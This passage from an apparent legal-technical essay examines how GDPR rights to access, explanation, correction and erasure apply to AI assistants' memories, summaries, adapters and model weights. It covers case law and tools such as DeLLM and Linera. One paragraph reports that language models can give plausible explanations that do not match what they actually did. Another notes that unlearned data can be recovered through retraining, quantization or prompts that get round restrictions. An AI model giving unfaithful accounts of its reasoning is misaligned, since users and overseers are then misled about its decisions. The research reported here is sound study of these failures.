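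An adapter contains no text to check a description against, so the provider would have to test how it behaves. The provider could ask the shared model the same 500 questions with and without Hanneke's adapter, and tell her where the answers differ. If the assistant recommended hotels near pharmacies only with the adapter, she would know that the adapter had stored something about health or medicine. The test would miss anything the questions didn't cover.

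### When the model changes before the reply

Suppose Hanneke sends her request on 1 October and gets an answer on 28 October. If a background process rewrites the system's memory of her every night, it has run 27 times in between.

Under the EDPB draft, the reply should reflect the situation when the request arrived, and must include data that may be wrong or unlawfully held. The provider should therefore save a copy of everything on 1 October, before changing or deleting anything. It must not let very short-lived data disappear while it prepares its reply. According to datenrecht.ch, the final guidelines let a controller keep data due for deletion a little longer for this purpose, because it is legally obliged to deal with the request.

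DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association for technology companies, objected that when data change constantly, a company may find it hard to identify what it has collected until the exact moment of the request. It wanted the scope of each request settled first. The objection is reasonable for logs and backups scattered over many systems, but weak for the memory itself, which the system already has to find whenever Hanneke uses the app.

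But a perfect copy from 1 October may not show her what the memory contained in September, when the assistant chose the hotel. A nightly rewrite may have removed the line, and the provider doesn't have to supply data it has already deleted. Keeping every old version would solve this but would weaken the GDPR's principle of storage limitation. A log of changes, kept for a few months, would be a fair compromise, with entries such as "12 September: added a possible thyroid condition, from chats in March, June and August".

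If the assistant searches Hanneke's past conversations and infers her illness afresh each time, without storing the conclusion, the provider could truthfully answer her access request by saying that it holds no such conclusion. She would get the transcripts, which contain the clues, but not an explanation of how the system combines them. If the provider keeps logs of what the assistant retrieved or of the model's intermediate reasoning, those logs are also personal data, and she is entitled to see them.

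Under the EDPB draft, the more often a database changes, the more often people may request access without their requests being excessive. Hanneke could therefore make several requests a year. A live page showing the complete memory would be easier for everyone, and the EDPB accepts self-service downloads. The Open Rights Group complained that download tools at the time left out the purposes and legal grounds for processing, so the page would need to include those too.

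### When the model makes a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

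The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the decisions. In almost all cases, though, banks refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

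The hotel suggestion falls far below this threshold because Hanneke can pick another hotel. Most ordinary recommendations and adverts also fall below it. But in guidance endorsed by the EDPB in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that an advert can reach the threshold if it exploits a weakness, for example by repeatedly offering expensive loans to someone in financial difficulty.

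This would change if other people relied on the user model. Suppose the provider turned Hanneke's memory into a health score and sold it to an insurer that almost always refused people with low scores. Under *SCHUFA*, the provider would count as making the decision. Because the score would use health data, Article 22 would also require her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

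Agents are harder to classify. Hanneke's assistant might turn down an interview for a better job because it is at half past eight and its memory lists her as useless in the mornings. Nobody reviewed the decision, and it could matter a great deal to her. The provider would argue that the agent was carrying out her wishes. That argument is convincing if she told it to refuse early appointments, but much less so if it inferred the rule. The CJEU has not ruled on such a case. A provider could avoid the problem by having the assistant ask her first, as long as the question makes clear what she would be giving up.

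### The explanation owed

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally. But the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that someone subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". However complex its system is, the company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in a way the person can understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either.

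The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result. This method suits language models because nobody has to interpret billions of weights. In the insurance example, the provider could run the decision 20 times with the thyroid line in the memory and 20 times without it. If the system refused Hanneke 18 times with the line and 3 times without it, she would know which line to dispute. If another entry, such as "often tired", carries much the same information, removing only the thyroid line would understate its influence, so the provider should also test related entries together.

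The provider shouldn't just ask the language model why it refused her, because the model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the system actually did. Someone has to check. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models tended to answer "A" to the next question too, then gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Those were much older models, but the legal point doesn't depend on their age.

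Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise them. The CJEU rejected that general rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the firm owed CK a proper explanation or better reasons for refusing one. She was still trying to enforce that decision more than five years later, when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. A user model updated every night would have changed nearly 2,000 times in that period.

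### Taking the model to another service

If Hanneke wants to switch assistants, Article 20 lets her take the data that she "has provided" in a machine-readable format, or have the old provider send it directly to the new one where that is technically feasible. This right to data portability applies only to automated processing based on consent or contract. A provider that relies on legitimate interest for its memory of her doesn't have to make that data portable, but it must still give her access to it.

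In guidelines from 2017, the European authorities read "provided" to include data a service observes, such as a search history or the heartbeats recorded by a fitness tracker. They excluded what the service infers from those data. Custers and Vrabec conclude that portability doesn't cover profiles and likely doesn't cover inferences. On that reading, Hanneke can take her chats and her viewing history, but not the thyroid line, the vector *u* or an adapter. The vector would be useless to another video site anyway, because that site's vectors point in different directions.

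A decent argument for the exclusion is that companies invest in their inferences, and a rival shouldn't get them for free. But the exclusion protects companies less than one might expect, since Hanneke can obtain the same line under Article 15 and paste it into the new assistant herself. The new assistant could also quickly reach the same wrong conclusion from her old chats. The exclusion probably hurts people with a companion chatbot most, because the summary built up over two years is what they want to keep.

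### When is a guess inaccurate?

Article 16 entitles Hanneke to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of her own. The article covers "inaccurate personal data" whoever produced them, so it is hard to see why Custers and Vrabec list inferences as outside this right. In *F.F.*, the Court also described access as a way for people to check that their data are correct, and it counted a company's own assessments as part of those data.

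The right to rectification is hard to apply to inferences, though. In an example from Custers and Vrabec, 55% of teenagers are gamers, so John, a teenager, has a 55% probability of being one. Even if John has never played a game, that statement of probability may still be correct. The provider could say the same about "probably has an underactive thyroid", which was a reasonable guess from three chats.

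One can check such guesses across many people. If the system writes "probably" about 1,000 people and only 300 have the illness, "probably" is wrong. If 800 have it, the system is working well, but the line about Hanneke may still be wrong because she may be one of the other 200.

The law deals with this by judging accuracy against the purpose for which the data were collected, as the CJEU did in *Deldits* (2025). The case concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary. The CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) recounts that the person received asylum in 2014 after producing medical certificates that their gender identity was male, and that the authorities then registered them as female. The ruling, reproduced in the FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), required the authority to correct the entry if it was inaccurate. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence,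 but never for proof of surgery.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what an entry is meant to record. In a later Hungarian case described by EU Law Analysis (2026), the claimant argued that because the register's entry was for "sex" rather than "sex at birth", it should show her lived gender identity.

The provider keeps the thyroid line to help choose Hanneke's hotel. If the tablets are her mother's, the line is wrong for that purpose, and her request to correct it should succeed even though it accurately records what the system guessed in September. Her word should be enough evidence, because a blood test would take up her time and give the provider more health data. A lender has better reason to ask for documents, since applicants can gain from lying, but hardly anyone benefits from misleading their own assistant about their thyroid.

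Under Article 18, she can require the provider to stop using the line while it checks the line's accuracy. If the provider has passed the line to anyone else, Article 19 requires it to tell them about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Joost's case needs a different remedy. If he found and disputed the note saying that he takes credit for Hanneke's work, the provider could hardly investigate who made which spreadsheet. But the provider could change the note to "Hanneke says that Joost takes credit for her work", which is accurate whoever is right about the spreadsheets. Assistants could write such notes that way from the start.

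### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that correction comes too late and covers too little. In their view, the CJEU's case law made it much easier for people to check the data used in an assessment than to check the assessment itself. They relied partly on *YS and Others* (2014), in which the Court held that an immigration official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data.

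"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposed a new right against "high-risk inferences", which invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify basing it on the chosen data and using it for the intended purpose, and show that its data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable, even if they couldn't prove it false.

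The line about Hanneke's thyroid would fail all three tests. A question about coffee is a poor basis for a diagnosis, a hotel booking doesn't require one, and the provider has presumably never measured how often such guesses are right. She could also win without telling the company anything about her health, which is an advantage over correction.

Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to opinions about people, and that it should. If they are right, part of the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted to fill doesn't exist. *F.F.* and *Dun & Bradstreet* have also narrowed the gap by giving people access to assessments and, for some decisions, an explanation.

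There are also practical objections to the proposal. "Reasonable" is a vague standard, and a company would have to justify methods that it regards as trade secrets. As with the legitimate interest test, the company would also have to justify types of inference rather than each inference. But the proposal would still add something, because no existing rule clearly requires a company to show that its guesses are reliable before it starts making them.

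### Complaints about false statements by chatbots

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb used the accuracy principle to challenge ChatGPT. It complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date, and that it couldn't block the date without also affecting other information about the person.

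The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for it. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped repeating the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that a general warning about mistakes doesn't make false data lawful.

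The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission was still handling it in March 2025. No authority is known to have published a final decision on either complaint.

Both complaints concern false statements that the shared model generated, so OpenAI had no stored line to edit. Hanneke is better off because someone can open her memory file and change the sentence. But noyb's worry that an error can survive after it stops appearing also applies to her.

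### Does a corrected guess come back?

Suppose Hanneke deletes the thyroid line. The chats from March, June and August remain, and so does her remark about being useless in the mornings. That night, the background process reads them again with the same instructions and language model, and may well produce the same conclusion.

A small chance of recreating the line each night becomes a much larger chance over a year. If the process has a probability *p* of recreating the line on any one night, and the nights are independent, the probability that the line returns at least once in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁶⁵. This is more than 99.9% when *p* = 2%, and about 31% when *p* = 0.1%.

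The most direct remedy is to store the correction as a separate note, such as "Hanneke says she doesn't have a thyroid condition", and require the process to follow it. This should work as long as no later rewrite drops the note. But the provider then permanently stores a statement about her health to avoid storing a guess about it. A note such as "Those tablets were for my mother" is worse, because it contains health data about someone who has never used the assistant.

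Marking the source reveals less, because nobody has to record who is ill. The system could label the June chat "asked on behalf of someone else, don't use for inferences about the user", which would remove the main evidence for the conclusion. For this to work, the system needs a list of the chats behind each inference, which would also help answer an access request. If the assistant searches old chats directly, it has to retrieve the label every time it retrieves the June chat.

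A general rule against guessing at illnesses would be even simpler, and would protect users who never look at what the assistant remembers about them. But it wouldn't help with other errors, such as a mistaken belief that Hanneke wants to leave her job.

On the video site, she can't edit the vector *u*. If she pressed "not interested" on videos about thyroid disease, the site might lower those videos in her list but leave *u* unchanged, so it could still suggest thyroid diets the following week. A proper correction would recalculate *u* without the videos that caused the mistake and keep them out of future updates.

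Changing a sentence that the system will probably write again within weeks can hardly count as taking "every reasonable step", as the accuracy principle requires, particularly once the user has told the provider that the sentence is wrong. Before telling Hanneke that it has dealt with her request, the provider could run the nightly update a few hundred times on a copy of her data and count how often the statement about her thyroid reappears.

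## Can a person's data be erased from the model and from what was inferred?

If the provider corrects the line about Hanneke's thyroid, it still holds a sentence about her thyroid. She may prefer to have that line deleted, along with the June question about levothyroxine that it was based on. Article 17 gives her a right to erasure (the "right to be forgotten"). The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) counts more than 500 published decisions on this right in cross-border cases, more than on any other subject.

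### When the provider has to erase

The right applies only if at least one of six grounds does:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground.
- The person objects successfully, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
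- The controller collected the data from a child for an online service, on the basis of consent.

Hanneke's best ground for erasing the thyroid line is unlawful processing, because the provider needed her explicit consent to store a guess about her health and never asked for it. The June question is harder, because if the provider keeps her chat history on the basis of contract, she has no consent to withdraw and no right to object. She can still argue that the provider no longer needs the chat. That should succeed, since an archive kept for her to reread has no purpose once she doesn't want it.

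The provider may refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a duty under EU or national law or a public task, public health, archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. None of these obviously covers a question about coffee. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities investigated how companies and public bodies handle erasure, and 764 of these organisations answered a questionnaire. The EDPB reports that some applied the exceptions automatically, without checking whether they fit the request, and that some refused requests by citing legitimate interest without weighing it against the person's interests.

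As with a correction, Article 19 requires the provider to tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, with the same exceptions, and to tell Hanneke who those recipients are if she asks. The CJEU took a broad view of such duties in 2022, in a case about a subscriber who wanted to be removed from the phone directories of the Belgian company Proximus. The court held that the authority could require Proximus to inform the other directories it had supplied, as well as the phone operator that had supplied Proximus.

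### What one deletion leaves behind

Suppose Hanneke opens the June chat in October and deletes her question. By then the system has used it many times.

| What remains | What it still contains | What erasing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply in June | How long to wait between the tablet and the coffee | Deleting the reply too |
| A saved note | "Asked about levothyroxine and coffee" | A record of which chat it came from |
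| The summary | "Often tired, probably thyroid-related" | Rewriting it without the June chat |
| The travel plan from September | A hotel near a pharmacy | A record of which memories the assistant used |
| Embeddings of the question and the notes | Numbers from which software can recover much of the text | Deleting them from the search index |
| Backups and leftover database pages | The question, word for word | Overwriting them, or destroying a key |
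| An adapter, if there is one | A small change across its weights | Training a new one |
| Another company's search logs | A search for hotels near a pharmacy | Telling that company |

Article 17 covers the inferences as well as the messages, but each item needs its own ground for erasure. The provider might accept that it must delete the question but claim that it still needs the summary.

After six months, Germany's public insolvency register deletes the record of someone's release from their remaining debts, but the credit agency SCHUFA copied these records and kept them for three years. In December 2023, the CJEU held that SCHUFA couldn't lawfully keep them after the register had deleted them, and had to erase them without undue delay. The parallel isn't exact, because the provider wrote Hanneke's summary itself instead of copying it, but the provider would have trouble explaining why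 it still needs a conclusion drawn from a message it no longer needs.

### Recording where each memory came from

A search for "levothyroxine" would find the June reply and the saved note but miss the summary and the travel plan, which never mention the medicine. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) proposes to solve this by recording which earlier messages were in a language model's input each time it writes something.

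A message "taints" any output that had it in its input, and any output that had a tainted output in its input. Hanneke's June question was in the input for the note, the note was in the input for the summary, and the summary was in the input for the travel plan, so the question taints all three. To delete a message, the system follows these links forward and deletes everything it reaches.

The rule is strict because it is hard to tell which parts of its input a language model used. It would be impractical for an ordinary chat assistant, which usually processes the whole conversation before each reply, because deleting one message would require deleting every later reply. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model at most five past messages, chosen for their similarity to the new question.

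In one test, an AI model invented 100 people and wrote ten facts about each, such as their job or how they get to work. A simulated user told the assistant these facts, then asked it to forget one. When Ohrimenko used GPT-5-nano with an ordinary conversation memory and simply asked it to forget, it still correctly answered 98.5% of questions about the facts it should have forgotten. With DeLLM this fell to 2.5%, close to the 1.7% the model guessed correctly with no memory. DeLLM still answered every question about the other facts correctly.

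Deleting every message that resembled the forgotten fact did much worse than DeLLM. In a test on 20 of the invented people, with a slightly older model, this method erased the fact as well as DeLLM only when the similarity threshold was so low that correct answers about other facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

DeLLM can reduce accuracy even when nobody deletes anything, since five messages may not include the relevant one. On a benchmark of long conversations, GPT-5-nano answered 69% of questions correctly with DeLLM and 76% when it could read everything. On a set of longer facts, DeLLM was slightly better. These tests used small, cheap models and mostly invented facts, so the exact numbers will differ for a large assistant, but Ohrimenko's examples show that similar gaps in deletion are easy to produce in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

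The system doesn't record links between the user's own messages. DeLLM would delete the assistant's proposal of late starts but keep Hanneke's reply that she is useless in the mornings, and the next summary could use that reply as evidence.

A deletion request can also be ambiguous. "Forget about the tablets" might mean the June question or everything about her health. Ohrimenko suggests that the system show the user the messages it is about to delete, with the reason for each, and ask for confirmation. This would also help the provider legally, because Hanneke could see that a "deleted" message had led to a summary and a travel plan, and decide what to do with each.

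DeLLM can also mark messages as unavailable instead of deleting them, but that wouldn't satisfy the GDPR, because the provider would still be storing them.

### Summaries that reread summaries

How much a deletion destroys depends mostly on how many messages went into each memory. Suppose a memory came from *f* messages, and the user deletes a random share *p* of all her messages. Each of the *f* messages survives with probability 1 − *p*. The memory survives only if all of them do, so its probability of surviving is

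(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If Hanneke deletes 1% of her messages, a note based on four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving, while a summary based on 200 has a 13% chance.

The number *f* includes indirect sources, which is why deletions so easily invalidate rewritten summaries. If the assistant writes each night's summary from the previous night's summary and the day's chats, the 1 October summary depends on every message since March. Deleting the June question invalidates every version written since that day, including the current one, and deleting a message from her first day would invalidate them all.

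*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested the formula on ten very long conversations from a public benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, wrote the memories in two ways. When it summarised whole sessions and reread some of its older memories, each memory was derived from about 182 messages on average, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. The formula, applied to each memory's own *f*, had predicted 77.2%. When the model wrote short notes from four messages at a time and reread no older memories, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, exactly as predicted.

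The loss need not be permanent, because the system can write new memories from the messages that remain. Ameur and colleagues scored the assistant's answers by how closely their words matched the right ones, using only questions whose evidence had survived the deletion. With session summaries, the score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after rewriting, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With short notes, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7 without any rewriting. Short notes, which make deletion easier, also gave better answers, at least with this model.

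The GDPR doesn't require a provider to delete everything the model wrote after processing the June question. A note that Hanneke likes short emails isn't about levothyroxine, even if the model processed both in the same batch. But sorting the notes by apparent relevance is risky. Ameur and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which linked each memory only to the three input items most similar to it. With session summaries, this rule left the topic of 13 out of 71 deleted secrets readable. Deleting broadly and then rewriting the notes from the remaining data avoids that risk and would restore Hanneke's note about emails.

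A provider that wants a single readable summary would probably do best to keep short notes, each drawn from few sources, and generate a new summary from them whenever they change. The summary would still depend on all the notes, but replacing it would take only one call to the model.

### Destroying the key

Even with a complete list of tainted memories, a provider may be unable to edit its backups. Half of the authorities that answered the EDPB had concerns about backups. Many controllers have no procedure for erasing data from them and wait until a newer backup overwrites the old one. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, since a company may need it intact after a ransomware attack. The company should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. Otherwise Hanneke's June question could return after a server failure. The EDPB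 may issue further guidance on how long "without undue delay" allows for backups.

A provider can avoid having to find every copy of the June question by encrypting it before storing it. The backups then contain only the encrypted version, and destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure.

With a separate key for each item, however, destroying the key to the June question leaves the summary readable. Ameur and colleagues solve this by deriving keys from other keys. In their system, Linera, the key to the thyroid line would be

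*k*(line) = *H*(*k*(March chat), *k*(June chat), *k*(August chat), *s*),

where *s* is a secret value for that line, and *H* is a function that is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. Without *k*(June chat), nobody can compute *k*(line), so the line becomes unreadable too. The same goes for anything the system wrote from the line. Linera encrypts the embeddings in small groups by the same method.

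The system computes the keys for the original messages from a single secret at the top of a tree, where each secret produces the two below it, so it doesn't store a long list of keys. In a small tree with eight messages at the bottom, the system destroys the key to the third message by deleting the top secret and keeping three lower ones, which cover the last four messages, the first two, and the fourth. It can compute the other seven keys from these but not the missing one, because the computation only runs downwards. Linera's real tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 stored secrets, or roughly a kilobyte.

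To test the system, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as an invented door code, in the ten conversations and let the model write session summaries and facts as usual. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and played the role of a thief who had all the files and the current keys.

| Method of deletion | Secrets the thief could recover, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
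| A separate key for each item or period | 67 |
| Linera, linking each memory to the three most similar items | 13 (topic only) |
| Linera, linking each memory to everything the model saw | 0 |

With separate keys, most secrets survived erasure because the language model had copied them from the encrypted messages into its own notes, and those copies had their own keys.

They also tested mem0, an open-source program that gives AI agents a memory. They searched for memories about three secrets and deleted every match. No active memory then mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in the program's files, partly because mem0 writes the text of deleted memories into a history table. With Linera added, the thief found nothing, but only 1 of the 11 memories remained after the deletion, because mem0 gives its model the last ten messages each time it writes a memory. In a longer run, 3 of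 130 remained. A provider that added Linera to such a program without giving the model fewer messages would have to rewrite nearly every memory after each deletion request.

The method works only if the provider has destroyed every earlier copy of the key secrets. The provider therefore can't keep them in the same backups as the data, because a thief could restore last month's keys and read everything. The software must also record the model's whole input, and it would miss memories that a tool read by another route. The encryption has to stay secure for as long as any copy of the data exists. Deletion doesn't affect anything that left the system earlier, such as the web search for a hotel, or anything that Hanneke said again elsewhere. The links between memories also stay readable, so a thief could learn that a deleted message from June had led to a dozen notes, though not what the notes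 contained.

Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under Article 17 is still open to interpretation. The EDPB found that some controllers answered erasure requests with partial masking or pseudonymisation, which is not enough. Destroying all copies of a key goes much further, because nobody can reverse it. Under the Court's test in *Breyer*, text that nobody can realistically read should no longer be personal data. In practice, it is hard to prove that every copy is gone. Ameur and colleagues write that an operator could show that no key exists anywhere, but their proof assumes this and covers only what a thief could then read. An authority would still have to inspect how the company stores and copies its keys.

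### Removing someone from a model's weights

Neither tracking nor key destruction affects weights that training has already changed. An adapter for one user is simple to deal with, because the provider can delete the file and the assistant goes back to treating Hanneke like anyone else. If she wants to remove only the June question, the provider has to train a new adapter on her remaining chats. That should take little compute, since the adapter has only some 65,000 numbers. Training the old adapter further would leave the effect of the question in it.

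If the provider has used her chats to train the shared model, the model contains no file of them to delete. A search engine can drop a page from its index when someone gives the page's address, but a language model has no such index. Staufer stresses that most removal methods assume somebody already knows what the model has learned about the person, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

Retraining the model without a person's data, known as exact unlearning, is certain to remove the data's influence but costs far too much to do for each person. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version that requires less retraining. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Each person's data then affect only one model, so the developer retrains only that one. This method suits smaller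 systems better than large language models, which need vast amounts of data in a single model to work well.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. A common approach continues the training with a different goal. Let *L*(keep) be the model's error on text that it should still know, and *L*(forget) its error on the text to be forgotten. The developer adjusts the weights to make

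*L*(keep) − *c* × *L*(forget)

as small as possible, which rewards the model for getting the second text wrong. If *c* is too small, the model still knows the text. If it is too large, the model gets worse at everything else.

The evidence so far suggests that such methods mostly hide information. Staufer concludes from earlier research that attackers can often recover unlearned information, either by training the model a little more or by using prompts that get round its restrictions. Deeb and Roger tested the effect of further training in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about the others, which couldn't be guessed from the facts used in retraining. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy. Retraining on different facts couldn't have restored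 this information if unlearning had removed it.

Zhang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that rounding a model's weights, which developers often do to make it smaller, can restore knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21% of that knowledge, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Unlearning changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can undo it. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4 at one decimal place.

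Both studies are two years old, and newer methods may resist these attacks better. Both attacks need access to the model's weights, which the providers of the large assistants don't share, so a stranger couldn't use the attacks to find Hanneke's question about coffee. But the provider has that access, so the attacks still matter for the claim that it has erased the question.

Regulators haven't agreed on what is enough to satisfy an erasure request, because they disagree about whether the weights contain personal data. A filter that stops the assistant from mentioning her might be enough under the Hamburg authority's view. Approximate unlearning could be enough under the EDPB's December 2024 opinion if serious attempts to recover the data failed, but the 2024 studies suggest that many methods would not meet that condition. A filter alone seems weaker still, because it doesn't change the weights.

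In the same opinion, the EDPB accepted that an authority can order a company to erase unlawfully used training data, and even the model itself where that is proportionate. An authority would be unlikely to order a model with a billion users erased because one chat was used unlawfully, but it might if the developer had unlawfully trained the model on everyone's private messages.

A more realistic remedy for one person is to delete her chats from the training data immediately, so that the next model isn't trained on them, and to retire the old model when the new one is ready. Developers now replace their models often enough for this to be useful. It works only if the new model is trained from scratch, because a model built by training the old one further, or by imitating its answers, could retain what the old one had learned.

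### When a court orders the company to keep deleted chats

A court might also order Hanneke's provider to keep her question even if the provider is willing to delete it. This happened to OpenAI in 2025, when *The New York Times* and other news organisations were suing it in New York for copyright infringement. They wanted its chat logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world as obstacles. In May, after the publishers asked again, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required the company to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion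 or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked the district judge to reconsider the preservation order and lost in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein found it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The argument has some force, since deleted evidence cannot be recovered. But the order also covered everyone who had deleted a chat about a private matter, such as an illness or a divorce.

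OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the order stopped this for free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, but not for Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. When asked on the same page whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order.

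The American order to keep deleted chats conflicted with Article 17. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so it didn't apply. The exception for legal claims fits better, because OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit and the text doesn't limit the exception to European courts. But the company may keep only what is necessary for the claim. Keeping all European users' deleted chats for months, in case some contained newspaper articles, is hard to describe as necessary when a sample might have been enough.

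The parties eventually agreed on an exception for Europe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If Hanneke had deleted her question in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept it some months longer than it had promised. The exception depends on where a request came from, not on where the user lives, so OpenAI would probably still have had to keep anything she had asked during a holiday in New York.

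Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs. A company in this position risks a penalty in New York for deleting too much and one in Europe for deleting too little. Cryptographic erasure would worsen the conflict, because a company that had destroyed a chat's key could not recover the chat for any court. A judge who wanted the evidence would have to forbid the company beforehand to destroy keys.

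### Does erasure damage the record?

*The Right to Be Remembered* (Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy, 2025) proposes a collective right to a truthful digital memory. In large shared models, this right would generally outweigh an individual's claim to erasure, even where the GDPR's existing exceptions don't apply. The paper argues that language models are becoming the place where people look up the past, and that because a chatbot gives a single answer instead of a search engine's list of sources, readers can't see who is missing. It compares removing data from a trained model to a lobotomy, and calls on developers to preserve the entire digital legacy of the dead in their models.

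They are right that unlearning can damage a model's other knowledge, and that the public would be worse informed if people could delete every true but embarrassing fact about themselves. But their evidence is mostly about losses that were not caused by erasure requests under Article 17, such as dead links, companies' choices of training data, and scientific articles that lack a permanent digital identifier. In a study they cite, about 60% of nearly 500,000 biomedical articles lacked one.

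Existing practice also protects the public record better than they suggest. Staufer reports that Google approved between 3.4% and 34.4% of requests, depending on the category, to remove pages about matters such as politics, professional life or wrongdoing from the results for a person's name. For pages about more sensitive matters, such as home addresses and sexual orientation, it approved between 48.2% and 96.8%. The GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data, although member states can make their own rules.

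The hard cases concern records that are true, old and about living people. The EDPB lists one, about the baptism register of the diocese of Ghent, that was pending before the CJEU in February 2026. Someone who has left the Church may want every trace of their membership erased, while the Church may want to know whom it has baptised.

Erasing Hanneke's memory file is much easier to justify. No historian has access to it, so deleting it takes nothing from the public record. If the tablets are her mother's, the thyroid line is wrong, and the argument from truth is even a reason to erase it.

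## Do the memory controls of today's assistants work?

If Hanneke wants to delete the thyroid line, she will probably use the delete button in the app's settings before she sends anyone an Article 17 request. She would also use the settings to see what the assistant has stored and to switch memory off. Most people will never exercise their GDPR rights against an assistant except through these settings. Researchers have begun to test these controls from the outside, and in several products the controls work only partly.

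### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created 96% of its memory entries without being asked, but they studied a fairly small group, mostly in Europe and the United States. Only 65 of the 80 participants had any memory entries.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) repeated the word search with 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The search covered requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near-matches to catch requests with typing errors. Users had asked for less than 5% of the 7,051 memory updates. Since two very different groups gave almost the same figure, the sample and the word list probably don't explain it. Zaman and Hoque also report that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses, much as Hanneke's assistant did.

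In the earlier study, 28% of the entries contained personal data and 7% contained special category data, most often about health. Legally, the 28% figure is too low, because the language model GPT-4o labelled the entries from their text alone. Every entry belonged to a known account, so nearly all of them were personal data.

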